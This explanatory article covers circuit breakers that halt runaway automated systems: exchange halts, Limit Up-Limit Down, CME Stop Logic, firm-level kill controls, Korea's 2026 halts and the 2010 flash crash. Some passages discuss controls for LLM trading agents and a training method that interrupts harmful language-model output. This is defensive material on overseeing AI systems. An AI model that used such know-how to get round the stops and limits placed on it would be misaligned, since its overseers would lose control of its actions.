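# Circuit breakers for runaway automated systems: triggers, timing and the cost of freezing agents

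## What a circuit breaker is and what it is meant to stop

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that stops or slows activity when a measured signal crosses a set threshold, and later lets the activity resume. The name comes from electrical engineering, where it means a pre-set switch that shuts off activity beyond a system's design capacity (Moser, 1990, *Circuit breakers*). US stock exchanges adopted rules of this kind after the crash of October 1987. Programmers use a version to keep one failing server from bringing down the others, and researchers now propose circuit breakers for AI programs that trade or otherwise act on their own.

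The danger in all these settings is that an automated system runs away, meaning that its output feeds back and enlarges its next output faster than people can respond. Feedback that doesn't cause growth is harmless enough. For example, the heat a thermostat turns on also feeds back to it, but causes it to switch the heating off. Slow growth is manageable because people have time to meet, argue and intervene.

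### A loop in a falling market

The best-documented runaways occurred in markets, so some trading terms are needed to describe them. An order is an instruction to buy or sell, and the order book is the list of orders waiting to trade. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and, according to the Futures Fundamentals glossary, stays on the book until it trades, it expires or the trader cancels it. A market order sets no price and trades immediately against the best orders on the book.

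Suppose the order book for one stock holds offers to buy 100 shares at $100, 100 at $99 and 100 at $98. A market order to sell 50 shares trades at $100. A market order to sell 250 instead fills all the offers at $100 and $99 and half of those at $98, so the last trade is 2 percent lower even though there was no news. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the US Treasury, the central bank and the two market regulators, defined liquidity as the ability to trade quickly and in large volume without substantially affecting the price. Volatility is how much the price swings over a given period.

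Suppose the market also has programs that sell automatically when the price falls. They sell a million shares for every 1 percent the price drops from its starting level, and each million shares sold lowers the price by another 0.8 percent. Bad news causes a first fall of 1 percent. The programs sell, and the price falls another 0.8 percent. They sell again, and it falls another 0.64 percent. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total fall is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 percent.

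If some buyers then withdraw, so that selling the same million shares lowers the price by 1.2 percent, the successive falls become 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and 2.07 percent. They total 7.4 percent after five rounds and 26 percent after ten. The programs are the same as before, but the ratio of each fall to the one before it has risen from below 1 to above 1. With a ratio *g* and a first fall of 1 percent, the total after *n* rounds is (*gⁿ* − 1)/(*g* − 1) percent. If *g* is above 1, the total keeps growing until the programs run out of shares or buyers return.

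Something close to this happened in the stock market crash of October 1987. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, traced much of the selling to portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a computer model sets how much stock an investor should hold at each level of the market. A typical model required selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall. Investors managed between $60 billion and $90 billion of stock this way. By the close on Friday, October 16, the market was down about 10 percent, so the models required at least $12 billion of sales, but the portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see the backlog and sold ahead of it. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent.

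Only about 3 percent of all US shares changed hands during the crash, yet stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. The Task Force attributed this to an "illusion of liquidity": each investor had counted on being able to sell, but the market could not absorb everyone's sales at once. According to the Task Force, a bad trade figure and a tax bill aimed at takeovers started the fall, and the loop of automatic selling enlarged it.

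The loop of 1987 was slow by later standards, since it took days and people carried out much of it. Prices can now jump and recover before anyone notices. The data firm Nanex used the name "mini flash crash" for an unbroken move of at least 0.8 percent in a single stock in under 1.5 seconds, and Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 of them between 2006 and 2011, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*.

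Not all of these are runaways. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that a single market order made the largest part of the move in at least 60 percent of the events they examined. Each of those orders was one large output with no loop behind it, like the 250-share sale in the example above but on a bigger scale. A rule that measures only the price cannot distinguish such an order from a runaway.

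Loops form outside markets too. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, describes programs that call a server on another machine and wait for its answer. If the server hangs, each waiting call ties up some of the caller's resources. When enough calls are waiting, the caller also stops responding, and the programs that depend on it start to wait too.

The newest candidates are LLM agents. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a great deal of text, repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through other software and observes the result. A trading agent of this type reads prices and news and places orders. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, point out that one agent's output instantly becomes another's input, and that builders copy a few published designs with the same models and news feeds, so one shock reaches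 many agents together. They cite more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood had reported by September 2026. The situation resembles that of 1987, when similar formulas governed at least $60 billion of stock.

### The five parts

Every circuit breaker has a signal, which is the quantity it measures, and a threshold, the value at which it fires. Together these make up the trigger. It also has a scope (what it stops), an action (what happens to the thing it stops) and a release (the rule by which activity resumes). The electrical device, the first US stock-market rule and the software pattern fill the five places differently:

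| Part | Electrical breaker in a building | US stock-market rule of October 1988 | Software pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Current in the circuit | Fall of the Dow from the previous day's close | Failed calls to a server |
| Threshold | The load the wiring can safely carry | 250 points, then 400 | For example, five failures in a row |
| Scope | Everything on that circuit | Stocks, stock options and stock-index futures | Calls that pass through that breaker |
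| Action | Cuts the current | Stops all trading | Returns an error without making the call |
| Release | A person resets the switch | The clock: one hour, then two | A trial call, after a wait |

In the electrical case, somebody sets the threshold in advance. As Moser puts it, the engineer accepts a temporary loss of the system's use in return for a smaller chance of permanent damage. The same trade-off applies in the other columns. One large difference is that an engineer can calculate the capacity of wiring, while the amount of selling a market can absorb depends on how many buyers are willing to stay, which can change within minutes.

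Exchanges limited price movements long before they borrowed the electrical term. Moser traces the first price limit in futures trading to the Dojima rice exchange in Japan in the early 18th century. (A future is a contract whose value follows the price of something else, such as rice or a stock index.) The first US price limit was three cents, on cotton, in 1917. The US futures regulator's glossary, reproduced in Justia's *Circuit Breakers*, gives the Task Force's January 1988 report as the first known use of "circuit breaker" for markets. In May of that year a presidential working group proposed the two halts, and the exchanges adopted them in October. The thresholds then corresponded to falls of roughly 12 and 19 percent.

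The Task Force argued that a halt would give firms time to settle up and check that everyone was solvent, and would let the exchange publicize the surplus of sell orders so that buyers might come forward. Knowing that trading could halt would also make it harder for investors to believe that they could sell huge amounts in a short time. The Task Force also preferred a planned halt to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure," because trading had stopped in patches in 1987 anyway, as order systems clogged, phone lines jammed and exchanges suspended one stock after another.

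Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted a circuit breaker for the extraordinary event in which the market's processes seem to be breaking down, as he said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* in May 1988. He would have left an orderly market alone, even if it was weak and dropping sharply.

The wide scope of the 1988 rule also came out of the crash. When the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system became useless for such trades, traders could no longer buy cheap index futures while selling the matching stocks. This took buyers away from the futures market, where prices then sank below those of the stocks themselves, and the gap put fresh downward pressure on stocks. The Task Force concluded that halts had to be coordinated because a halt in one market can destabilize another.

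The three devices differ most in how they release, and the software version has the most careful release. In its normal state the breaker is *closed*, which in electrical terms means that current flows. Each failure adds one to a count, and in Fowler's simple example any success resets the count to zero. When the count reaches the threshold, the breaker goes *open* and every further call gets an immediate error, which spares both the caller and the failing server. After a set wait the breaker is *half-open*, and the next call goes through as a test. The breaker closes if that call succeeds; otherwise the wait starts again. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* is stricter, since it counts only failures within a given interval and requires a set number of successes in a row before the breaker closes.

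The software breaker tests whether the fault has gone before it restores full traffic. The 1988 market rule had no such test, so trading resumed after an hour regardless of what had happened to the sell orders.

### Halts, freezes, slowdowns, limits and kill switches

A trading halt stops everyone from trading a stock, or all stocks if the halt is market-wide, so no trader gains a head start on the others. A freeze stops a single agent while the rest of the system keeps running. This disrupts the system less than a halt does, provided the fault lies in that agent. If many agents are selling for the same reason, freezing one of them hardly changes the feedback loop. A freeze also puts the agent at a disadvantage that a halt does not, because the price can move while the agent can't respond.

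A slowdown lets activity continue, but at a lower speed. The New York Stock Exchange's "sidecar" rule was one example. When index futures fell by a set amount, the exchange diverted automated program orders into a separate file for five minutes, matched buyers there with sellers, and told its dealers about any surplus. The rule took effect 37 times in 1997. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the orders in those files never showed an imbalance large enough to justify halting a stock.

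Unlike all of these, a hard limit need not wait for an emergency. It is a cap on position size or losses, enforced by software outside the trading agent. If the cap is one million shares and the agent decides to sell ten million, the rest of the order never reaches the market. Outside enforcement matters a good deal with LLM agents, because a stop that goes through the model must wait for the model's answer, which may be the very thing that has gone wrong. For this reason, Wang and Saxena distinguish between the exchange's own pause, a control that freezes an agent's orders without going through the model, and loss limits that sit outside the agent.

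A kill switch, which may be triggered automatically, stops a system until someone decides to restart it. This makes it safer than an automatic restart when a fault persists, but much more disruptive when there was no fault. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting protocols for their AI models.

The term has another use, which can mislead anyone who searches for it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a method of training language models. It trains a model on examples of harmful output so that its internal representations, the numbers it computes as it writes, move away from those that normally lead to such output. On ordinary text, the training keeps the representations close to their original values. When the trained model starts a harmful answer,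 the altered representations interrupt its internal process and the answer breaks off. The method changes the model itself and does not freeze an agent, so it needs no release step to restart halted activity.

### In time, to any purpose, at what price

A circuit breaker has to fire in time. In the growing loop above, the price crosses a 7 percent threshold in the fifth round, when it is down 7.4 percent. If the halt takes effect three rounds later, the price has fallen 16.5 percent. Such a delay gives people time to meet if a round takes a day, as it roughly did in 1987, but if a round takes a fraction of a second, both the measuring and the stopping have to be automatic.

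A halt interrupts the rounds of selling, but traders may still want to sell when it ends. The weekend of October 17 and 18, 1987 was in effect a two-day halt. During it, one portfolio insurer told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday, and customers of some mutual funds asked to withdraw large sums. Almost $500 million of sell orders were waiting in the New York exchange's automated system before it opened on Monday. A halt helps only if buyers arrive, someone repairs the faulty program, or the sellers reconsider before it ends.

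The Task Force conceded that halts can lock investors in and disrupt hedging, the trades that firms make to offset their risks. Arthur Levitt, chairman of the SEC, the US securities regulator, told senators in 1998 that "markets operate best when they are open" and that only very rare occasions justified even a short pause. Moser adds a drawback that is easy to overlook at the design stage. Engineers set the threshold with the system's expected uses in mind, and they discover the value of its other uses only when the breaker has cut them off.

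## How exchange halts are triggered, applied and lifted

An order for a US stock is subject to several circuit breakers. The broker's software checks the order itself, a moving price band limits trading in each stock, and a market-wide halt can stop trading in all stocks. Each layer measures something different, so a fault that one misses can still trigger another.

### Market-wide halts in the United States

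The 1988 rule set its thresholds in Dow points, so a given threshold became a smaller percentage fall as stocks rose. The exchanges had raised the upper threshold to 550 points by October 27, 1997, but a fall of about 7 percent that day was still enough to close the New York Stock Exchange early.

The current rule sets its thresholds as percentage falls in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, from the previous day's close. According to the SEC, they are 7 percent (Level 1), 13 percent (Level 2) and 20 percent (Level 3). The exchanges convert them into index points every day, so after a close at 7,000 the thresholds are 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600.

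A Level 1 or Level 2 fall before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes. From 3:25 until the close at 4:00, the same fall does not halt trading, according to the SEC's investor guide to *stock market circuit breakers*. Without this exception, a halt that began at 3:50 would run past the close. A Level 3 fall at any time ends trading for the day.

According to the trading firm Optiver's *5 things you should know about* market-wide circuit breakers, the halts cover every stock on US exchanges, whether or not it belongs to the S&P 500, all stock options, and some index products on futures exchanges. The rule does not apply in the early-morning and evening sessions.

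Each level can trigger only one halt a day, which leaves some large moves uncovered. If the index falls to 6,510 at 10:00 and trading resumes at 10:15, it can then drop to 6,100 in a minute, or recover to 6,900 and fall back to 6,200, without another halt. The trigger depends on how far the index is below the previous day's close, not on how fast it fell, so a 7 percent decline over five hours halts trading but a 6.9 percent drop in ten seconds does not.

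### Limit Up-Limit Down

A single stock can collapse while the index barely moves. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) covers that case by keeping each stock's price inside a moving band. The SEC approved LULD as a pilot in May 2012, after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, and made it permanent in April 2019. The exchanges run it through the LULD Operating Committee, which publishes the procedure.

The band starts from a reference price, the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. Central processors, which combine quotes from all US exchanges, calculate the reference price. They keep each one for at least 30 seconds and replace it only if the new average differs by at least 1 percent.

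For stocks above $3, the band extends 5 percent either side of the reference price if the stock is in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, and 10 percent for most other stocks. Cheaper stocks get wider bands because a few cents are a large percentage of a low price. The band is 20 percent for stocks between $0.75 and $3, and the smaller of 15 cents and 75 percent for stocks below $0.75. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for stocks in either index and for stocks below $3.

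Nobody may trade outside the band. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower edge, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper edge, the stock enters a *limit state* and a 15-second clock starts. Take a large company's stock with a reference price of $25:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. A faulty program starts to sell. |
| 11:00:08 | The program has used up all the buy orders above $24.20. |
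| 11:00:12 | It has used up the rest down to $23.75 and offers another 8,000 shares at that price. The limit state begins. The best remaining buy order, at $23.60, lies outside the band and cannot trade. |
| 11:00:20 | New buyers have taken 5,000 of the 8,000 shares. If they had taken them all, or if the seller had canceled the rest, normal trading would have resumed. |
| 11:00:27 | The clock runs out with 3,000 shares unsold. The exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every US exchange. |
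| 11:05:27 | The stock can reopen, unless the listing exchange extends the pause by five minutes. |

The pause starts 27 seconds after the fault, but the price stops falling after 12 seconds because the band blocks any trade below $23.75. The wait therefore adds little to the price drop, and it gives buyers a chance to absorb a single large order without a halt.

The stock reopens with an auction at its listing exchange, as Cboe's *LIMIT UP LIMIT DOWN FAQS* explains. In an auction, orders collect without trading, and the exchange then picks the one price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose these orders have arrived by 11:05:27:

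| Price | Shares that buyers want at this price | Shares that sellers offer at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23.80 | 15,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| $24.00 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $24.20 | 4,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |

The stock reopens at $24.00, and everyone in the auction trades at that price. This price becomes the new reference, so the band becomes $22.80 to $25.20. The auction tests whether buyers and sellers can agree on a price, which the 1988 rule didn't do, but trading can still resume before anyone has fixed the fault. If the program is still faulty, it can start again and push the price down another 5 percent from $24.00.

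If the lower edge is $23.75, the best bid $23.60 and the best offer $23.90, the bid is too low to trade, but the offer is still above the edge, so the clock doesn't start. The committee calls this a *straddle state*, and the listing exchange may declare a pause if trading in the stock looks abnormal. A stock still paused during the last ten minutes of the day does not reopen for normal trading, and the exchange goes straight to its closing procedure.

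Because the reference price follows the market, LULD can miss a large fall that happens slowly. Suppose a stock falls steadily by 1.5 percent a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average then stays about 4 percent above the current price. Even when the processors are slow to update the reference price, the stock trades less than 5 percent below it, so the stock can lose 36 percent in half an hour without a pause. The market-wide rule has the opposite weakness, as it can miss a fall that is fast but shallow. The two rules partly make up for each other, but the market-wide rule catches a slow fall only if it reaches the whole market.

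The choice of reference price also has a large effect on false halts. When a stock did not trade in the opening auction, the day's first reference price used to be the midpoint between the opening bid and offer, which can be far from any sensible price when there are few orders. A change to the plan replaced it with the previous close. SEC economist Paul Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses became more than 75 percent less frequent after the change. The drop was largest among smaller stocks and in the first half hour of trading. Most of the earlier pauses thus came from a poor reference price.

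### Futures pauses and European auctions

Futures exchanges use price limits as well as halts. A price limit blocks trades beyond a set price but lets other trading continue. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on stock-index futures, the Chicago exchange operator CME Group describes a two-minute monitoring period during which it rejects offers to sell below the current limit but still allows trades at or above it. When the S&P 500 falls 20 percent, futures and stock trading both end for the day. Futures trading resumes at 5:00 that evening, Chicago time, when the next day's session opens.

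CME also has a much faster rule, Stop Logic, for chains of stop orders. A stop order to sell becomes active only when the price falls to a set level. If there are stop orders at 99, 98 and 97, the sale from one can push the price down to the next, which is a small-scale version of the loop described in section 1. The matching software calculates how far such a chain would move the price. If the resulting price is outside a preset range, trading in the contract pauses for a few seconds while new orders come in, then reopens at a single price. This rule produced the five-second pause of May 6, 2010. It takes effect before the damaging trades happen because the dormant orders are already in the exchange's book, but it can't account for orders that a trader's program hasn't sent yet.

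European stock exchanges have long used *volatility auctions*. The venue compares the price of the next possible trade with two reference prices, usually those of the last trade and the last auction. If the price is too far from either, the venue blocks the trade and switches the stock from continuous trading to an auction, typically for a few minutes. Switching without LULD's 15-second wait stops a fault sooner, but it also interrupts trading for a single large order that buyers might have absorbed in that time.

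EU law sets no common percentage for triggering a halt and leaves the thresholds to trading venues. The main trading directive, MiFID II, requires a regulated market to be able to halt or constrain trading after a significant price movement within a short period. The venue must calibrate its thresholds to the liquidity of the asset and the types of market and user. A 2024 directive, which member states had to write into national law by September 29, 2025, added emergencies as a ground for a halt. It also requires venues to publish the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles behind their main technical settings.

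European and U.S. halts differ most in scope. A volatility auction in Frankfurt does not by itself stop trading in the same stock in Paris or Milan. If the halted venue matters for the stock's liquidity, it must notify its regulator, and the authorities then consider whether to stop trading elsewhere. In the United States, LULD automatically pauses a stock on all venues at once. The Task Force's 1988 warning that a halt in one market can destabilize another therefore applies more strongly to the European arrangement. However, a faulty price on one European venue disrupts only that venue.

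### Controls inside the firm

An exchange sees only the orders that reach it. The firms that send them must have controls of their own, and these act earlier.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. A broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. These thresholds depend on the customer's finances rather than market conditions. The broker must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. It generally has to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer's trading program cannot switch them off.

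The same fact explains the rule's weakness, because a thousand firms can each stay within their own limits and together still sell more than the market can absorb, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987.

EU rules from 2017 for firms that use trading algorithms contain similar caps on the price, value and volume of an order. They also require *kill functionality*, which is the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues where it trades. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order belongs to, which they need in order to use the kill functionality well. Canceling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm that has already bought too much still owns the shares and has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

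The same EU rules require a firm to count how often a strategy has executed repeatedly. After a set number of repetitions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on, which is an unusually strict condition for release. An algorithm stuck in a loop would trip this control even if each order were small and the market price hardly moved. The firm must also monitor its algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. That is quick by human standards, but a program that sends hundreds of orders a second could send a thousand or more in that time.

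### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently used these designs the most intensively. When KOSPI, the main index of the country's stock market, stays at least 8 percent below the previous day's close for one minute, the Korea Exchange halts all stocks in that market for 20 minutes. For the next ten minutes, trades take place only at a single auction price. Falls of 15 and 20 percent trigger the later stages, again after one minute, and the 20 percent stage ends trading for the day, according to NewsTomato's *Circuit Breaker After 8% KOSPI Plunge* (2026).

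The next level down is a milder measure called the sidecar, like the old New York rule. When futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large Korean companies, fall at least 5 percent for one minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Other trading continues, and there is also a version for sharp rises.

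The KOSPI halt of July 29, 2026 was the ninth of the year and the 15th since the rule began in December 1998, according to exchange figures reported in Moon's *A 4% Fall Is Nothing* (2026). *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), a Yonhap story carried by The Korea Times that day, called it the eighth "this year," which is one too low. Yonhap had itself counted the July 13 halt as the seventh, in a story The Korea Times also carried, and there was another halt on July 28.

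The same discrepancy appeared on November 6. *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), a Yonhap report in The Korea Times, gave the number of halts as ten, while Yoon's *US 'AI Shock' Devastates Korean Stocks* (2026) gave the correct figure of 11. The rule had halted trading only six times in the 27 years before 2026, mostly during global shocks such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

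The sidecar fired far more often. Moon counted 43 activations by July 29, 23 after falls and 20 after rises. In July it fired on 14 of the first 20 trading days. A control that activates this often is no longer reserved for emergencies, and traders can plan around it.

What happened after the halts varied a good deal. On four of the days, KOSPI moved as follows, with each figure measured from the previous close:

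| Date | Start of halt | Fall at the halt | Fall after reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 23 | 2:33 p.m. | 8.07% | 9.99% at the close |
| July 28 | 10:13 a.m. | 8.02% | 10.84% at the close |
| July 29 | 12:32 p.m. | 8.02% | 5.98% at the close |
| November 6 | 9:03 a.m. | 8.8% | 7.8% at 9:48 a.m., about 5% by 2:10 p.m. |

On June 23, investors were taking profits in chipmakers' shares, and the halt came less than an hour before the close, NewsTomato reported that afternoon. *KOSPI Closes in the 8,200s After 10% Plunge* (Kim, 2026) reports that the KOSPI lost almost 2 more percentage points by the end of the day. July 28 was worse, with the index down more than 11 percent at one point after trading resumed and the day's loss the fourth largest in its history in percentage terms, according to NewsTomato.

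The market recovered after the halts on July 29 and November 6. Neither these recoveries nor the further falls in June and July prove whether the halts worked, because nobody can observe the same day without a halt. The falls do show that a 20-minute halt did not guarantee a calmer market. On most of these days there was no sign of a faulty program. Investors had reasons to sell that still existed when trading resumed, including new fighting between the United States and Iran on July 13 and, in November, fears that US election results would slow the building of AI data centers.

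November 6 also shows that in a fast market the index can fall further past the threshold during the minute used to confirm that the drop is not a momentary error. KOSPI opened 2.2 percent down at 9:00. When the halt began three minutes later, it was down 8.8 percent at 4,911.91, according to Seoul Shinmun's *KOSPI Circuit Breaker Three Minutes After Opening* (2026). That was 0.8 percentage points past the threshold, compared with at most 0.07 points on the other three days. After trading reopened, the exchange also activated a sidecar at about 9:34. *KOSPI Recovers 5,100 After Circuit Breaker* (Lee, 2026) reports that the index had climbed back above 5,100 by early afternoon.

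When trading halted on July 29, KOSPI was about 18 percent below its July 27 close, well past the 15 percent stage. But the exchange resets its reference price daily, so only the 8 percent stage was triggered on each of the two days. The reset also allows long declines, because a market-wide halt limits how far prices can move without an interruption but sets no minimum price. KOSPI fell from about 9,100 before the June 23 drop to 4,211 on the morning of November 23, a loss of more than half.

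The scope of the halts also mattered, because KOSDAQ, Korea's market for smaller companies, has its own index and circuit breaker. On July 29 KOSDAQ halted at 12:19, while KOSPI stocks traded for another 13 minutes before they halted too. During those minutes, an investor who urgently needed cash could sell only the larger stocks. It is unknown whether this hastened the second halt, but the US rule avoids the problem by halting all stocks together.

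### The designs compared

| Design | Signal | Threshold | Scope | Length | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 against previous close | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | All US stocks and stock options, some index futures | 15 minutes; rest of the day at 20% | Clock |
| LULD | Best bid or offer against five-minute average price | 5% for large companies and 10% for most others above $3, for 15 seconds | One stock, on all US exchanges | 5 minutes, with a possible extension of 5 | Auction at the listing exchange |
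| CME Stop Logic | Price that a chain of stop orders would reach | Preset range for each contract | One futures contract | A few seconds | Reopening at a single price |
| European volatility auction | Price of next trade against last trade and last auction | Set by each venue | One stock on one venue | Typically a few minutes | Auction |
| US market access rule | Price and size of orders, credit or capital in use | Set by each broker | One order or one customer | No fixed length | Next order that passes the checks |
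| EU limit on repeated executions | Number of repeated executions | Set by each firm | One trading strategy | No fixed length | Decision by a member of staff |
| EU kill functionality | No fixed signal | Judgment of the firm | Any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders | No fixed length | Decision by the firm |
| Korean sidecar for falls | KOSPI 200 futures | Fall of 5% for one minute | Program trading | 5 minutes | Clock |
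| Korean market-wide halt | KOSPI against previous close | Falls of 8%, 15% and 20%, each for one minute | All stocks in the KOSPI market | 20 minutes at 8%; rest of the day at 20% | Clock, then 10 minutes of single-price trading |

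## The 2010 flash crash and its five-second pause

On May 6, 2010, the main US stock indexes fell more than 5 percent within five minutes and regained more than 5 percent in the next ten. Index futures stopped falling when CME's Stop Logic rule paused trading in them for five seconds. Both the exchange and the regulators' staff credited the pause with helping the market recover.

The SEC investigated jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from May 18, a final staff report from September 30, and an advisory committee's recommendations from February 2011.

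### The afternoon of May 6

The crash centered on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. It trades only on CME's electronic platform, and market-wide news usually moves its price before it moves stocks.

Worries about Greek debt pushed the Dow down 1.5 percent between the opening and 2:00 p.m. New York time. At 2:32, according to the final staff report quoted in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash*, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge stocks it owned. The staff did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

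The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the order was filled. This created a feedback loop between volume and selling. Suppose traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders buy those and pass them back and forth, volume may rise to 80,000. The program then sells 7,200, although no investor has agreed to hold more contracts. The same company had run a sell program at least this large within the previous 12 months, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. According to the final staff report, the earlier program took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

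| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. |
| 2:41 | The fall steepens. Over the next few minutes, high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grow by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1,056 and Stop Logic pauses trading. The sell program has sold about 35,000 contracts. |
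| 2:45:33 | The E-mini reopens near its low and starts to rise. |
| 2:47:59 | The last of the 30 Dow stocks reaches its low. |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes. |
| 2:53 | The E-mini is back at 1,118. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its level before the drop, and most stocks have recovered too. |

By the time of the pause, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group testified that month that in the last half second before the pause, several traders sold a combined 1,100 contracts and the price fell 12.75 points. Over the week of the crash, about 500 contracts were typically waiting at the best price. With similar numbers at the next few prices, a sale of 1,100 would have moved the E-mini by perhaps half a point.

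Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause. The exchange then reopened the contract with the same auction that starts each trading day.

### Which safeguards fired

The first threshold of the market-wide rule then in force was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, set at 1,050 points for that quarter. The Dow's low of 9,872.57 was 995 points below the previous close, about 55 points short of the threshold. Even a 1,050-point fall would not have stopped trading, because the first-level halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. At 2:45, closing the market would have required a 20 percent fall.

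No trading halt for individual stocks applied across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a stock after a sharp move under its own rule, but other exchanges kept trading it at full speed, and impatient sellers could send their orders there. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), some people thought the slowdown pushed selling onto exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it gave buyers time to arrive and absorb some of the excess sell orders.

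Exchanges also had a procedure called self-help, which closely resembles the software breaker in section 1. An exchange may stop sending orders to another exchange that repeatedly fails to respond within a second. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges did this to NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like stocks. Self-help keeps an exchange from waiting on a slow partner, but it also cuts sellers off from any buy orders at the other exchange.

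The most widely triggered safeguards were the trading firms' own. Many firms had set their systems to stop automatically when prices moved beyond a preset range, so that staff could check the data and the firm's positions. The final staff report describes how some firms then quoted worse prices or smaller amounts, while others left the market entirely. One firm's withdrawal matters little, but if most firms set similar thresholds, a fall that reaches them removes many buyers at once. The firms were in effect freezing their own trading agents, and together these pauses helped turn a shortage of buyers into a collapse.

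### Shares at a cent and at $100,000

Most stocks fell about as far as the indexes. About 86 percent of US-listed securities fell no more than 10 percent below their 2:40 p.m. price that day. Some of the rest traded at a cent, including shares of the consulting firm Accenture, which had been worth around $40. A few, including Apple and the auction house Sotheby's, traded at about $100,000 a share.

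These prices came from *stub quotes*. Many exchanges required firms called market makers to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that didn't want to trade could comply by offering to buy at a cent and sell at $100,000, assuming that better orders would always be filled first. On May 6 the better orders disappeared. Suppose a $40 stock has buy orders for 300 shares at $39.90 and 200 at $38, and after that only a stub quote. A market order to sell 1,000 shares then sells 500 at ordinary prices and the other 500 at a cent. Similarly, a market order to buy that uses up all the ordinary offers can fill the rest at $100,000.

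Many individual investors had left stop orders, so falling prices triggered more market orders to sell. But short sales, in which traders sell borrowed shares, made up about 70 percent of trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50.

In the preliminary count, 11,510 trades took place at least 90 percent below the 2:40 price. They involved 3.55 million shares and totaled $557,516, or about 16 cents a share.

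After the close, the exchanges canceled trades executed between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. The final staff report counts more than 20,000 such trades in over 300 securities, many of them ETFs. Sales at smaller losses stood. Procter & Gamble's shares, for example, fell 36 percent from their 2:40 price to $39.37, so anyone who sold at that price lost about $22 a share. The preliminary figures add up to about 87,000 trades at losses of between 10 and 60 percent.

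The exchanges did not choose the 60 percent threshold for canceling trades until after the crash, so buyers could not know during it which trades would stand. A trader who bought shares cheaply and resold them at a small profit could have the purchase canceled but not the sale. This uncertainty gave buyers another reason to stay away.

### The dispute over causes

In the staff's account, high-frequency traders, longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs absorbed the program's first sales. High-frequency traders use fast computers to buy and sell many times a day and rarely hold much for long. Arbitrageurs bought the now cheaper E-minis while selling stocks or an ETF that tracks the S&P 500, which spread the selling to the stock market. When the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought, the program kept selling, and it sold faster as volume rose. But CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton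 saw "no one culprit" in these findings, and in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) he pointed to the bad news from Europe and to liquidity that was already falling before the program started.

CME Group (2010) objected that the fund company made less than 5 percent of all E-mini sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customers, but the timing of the sales makes it hard to argue that the program alone drove the price down.

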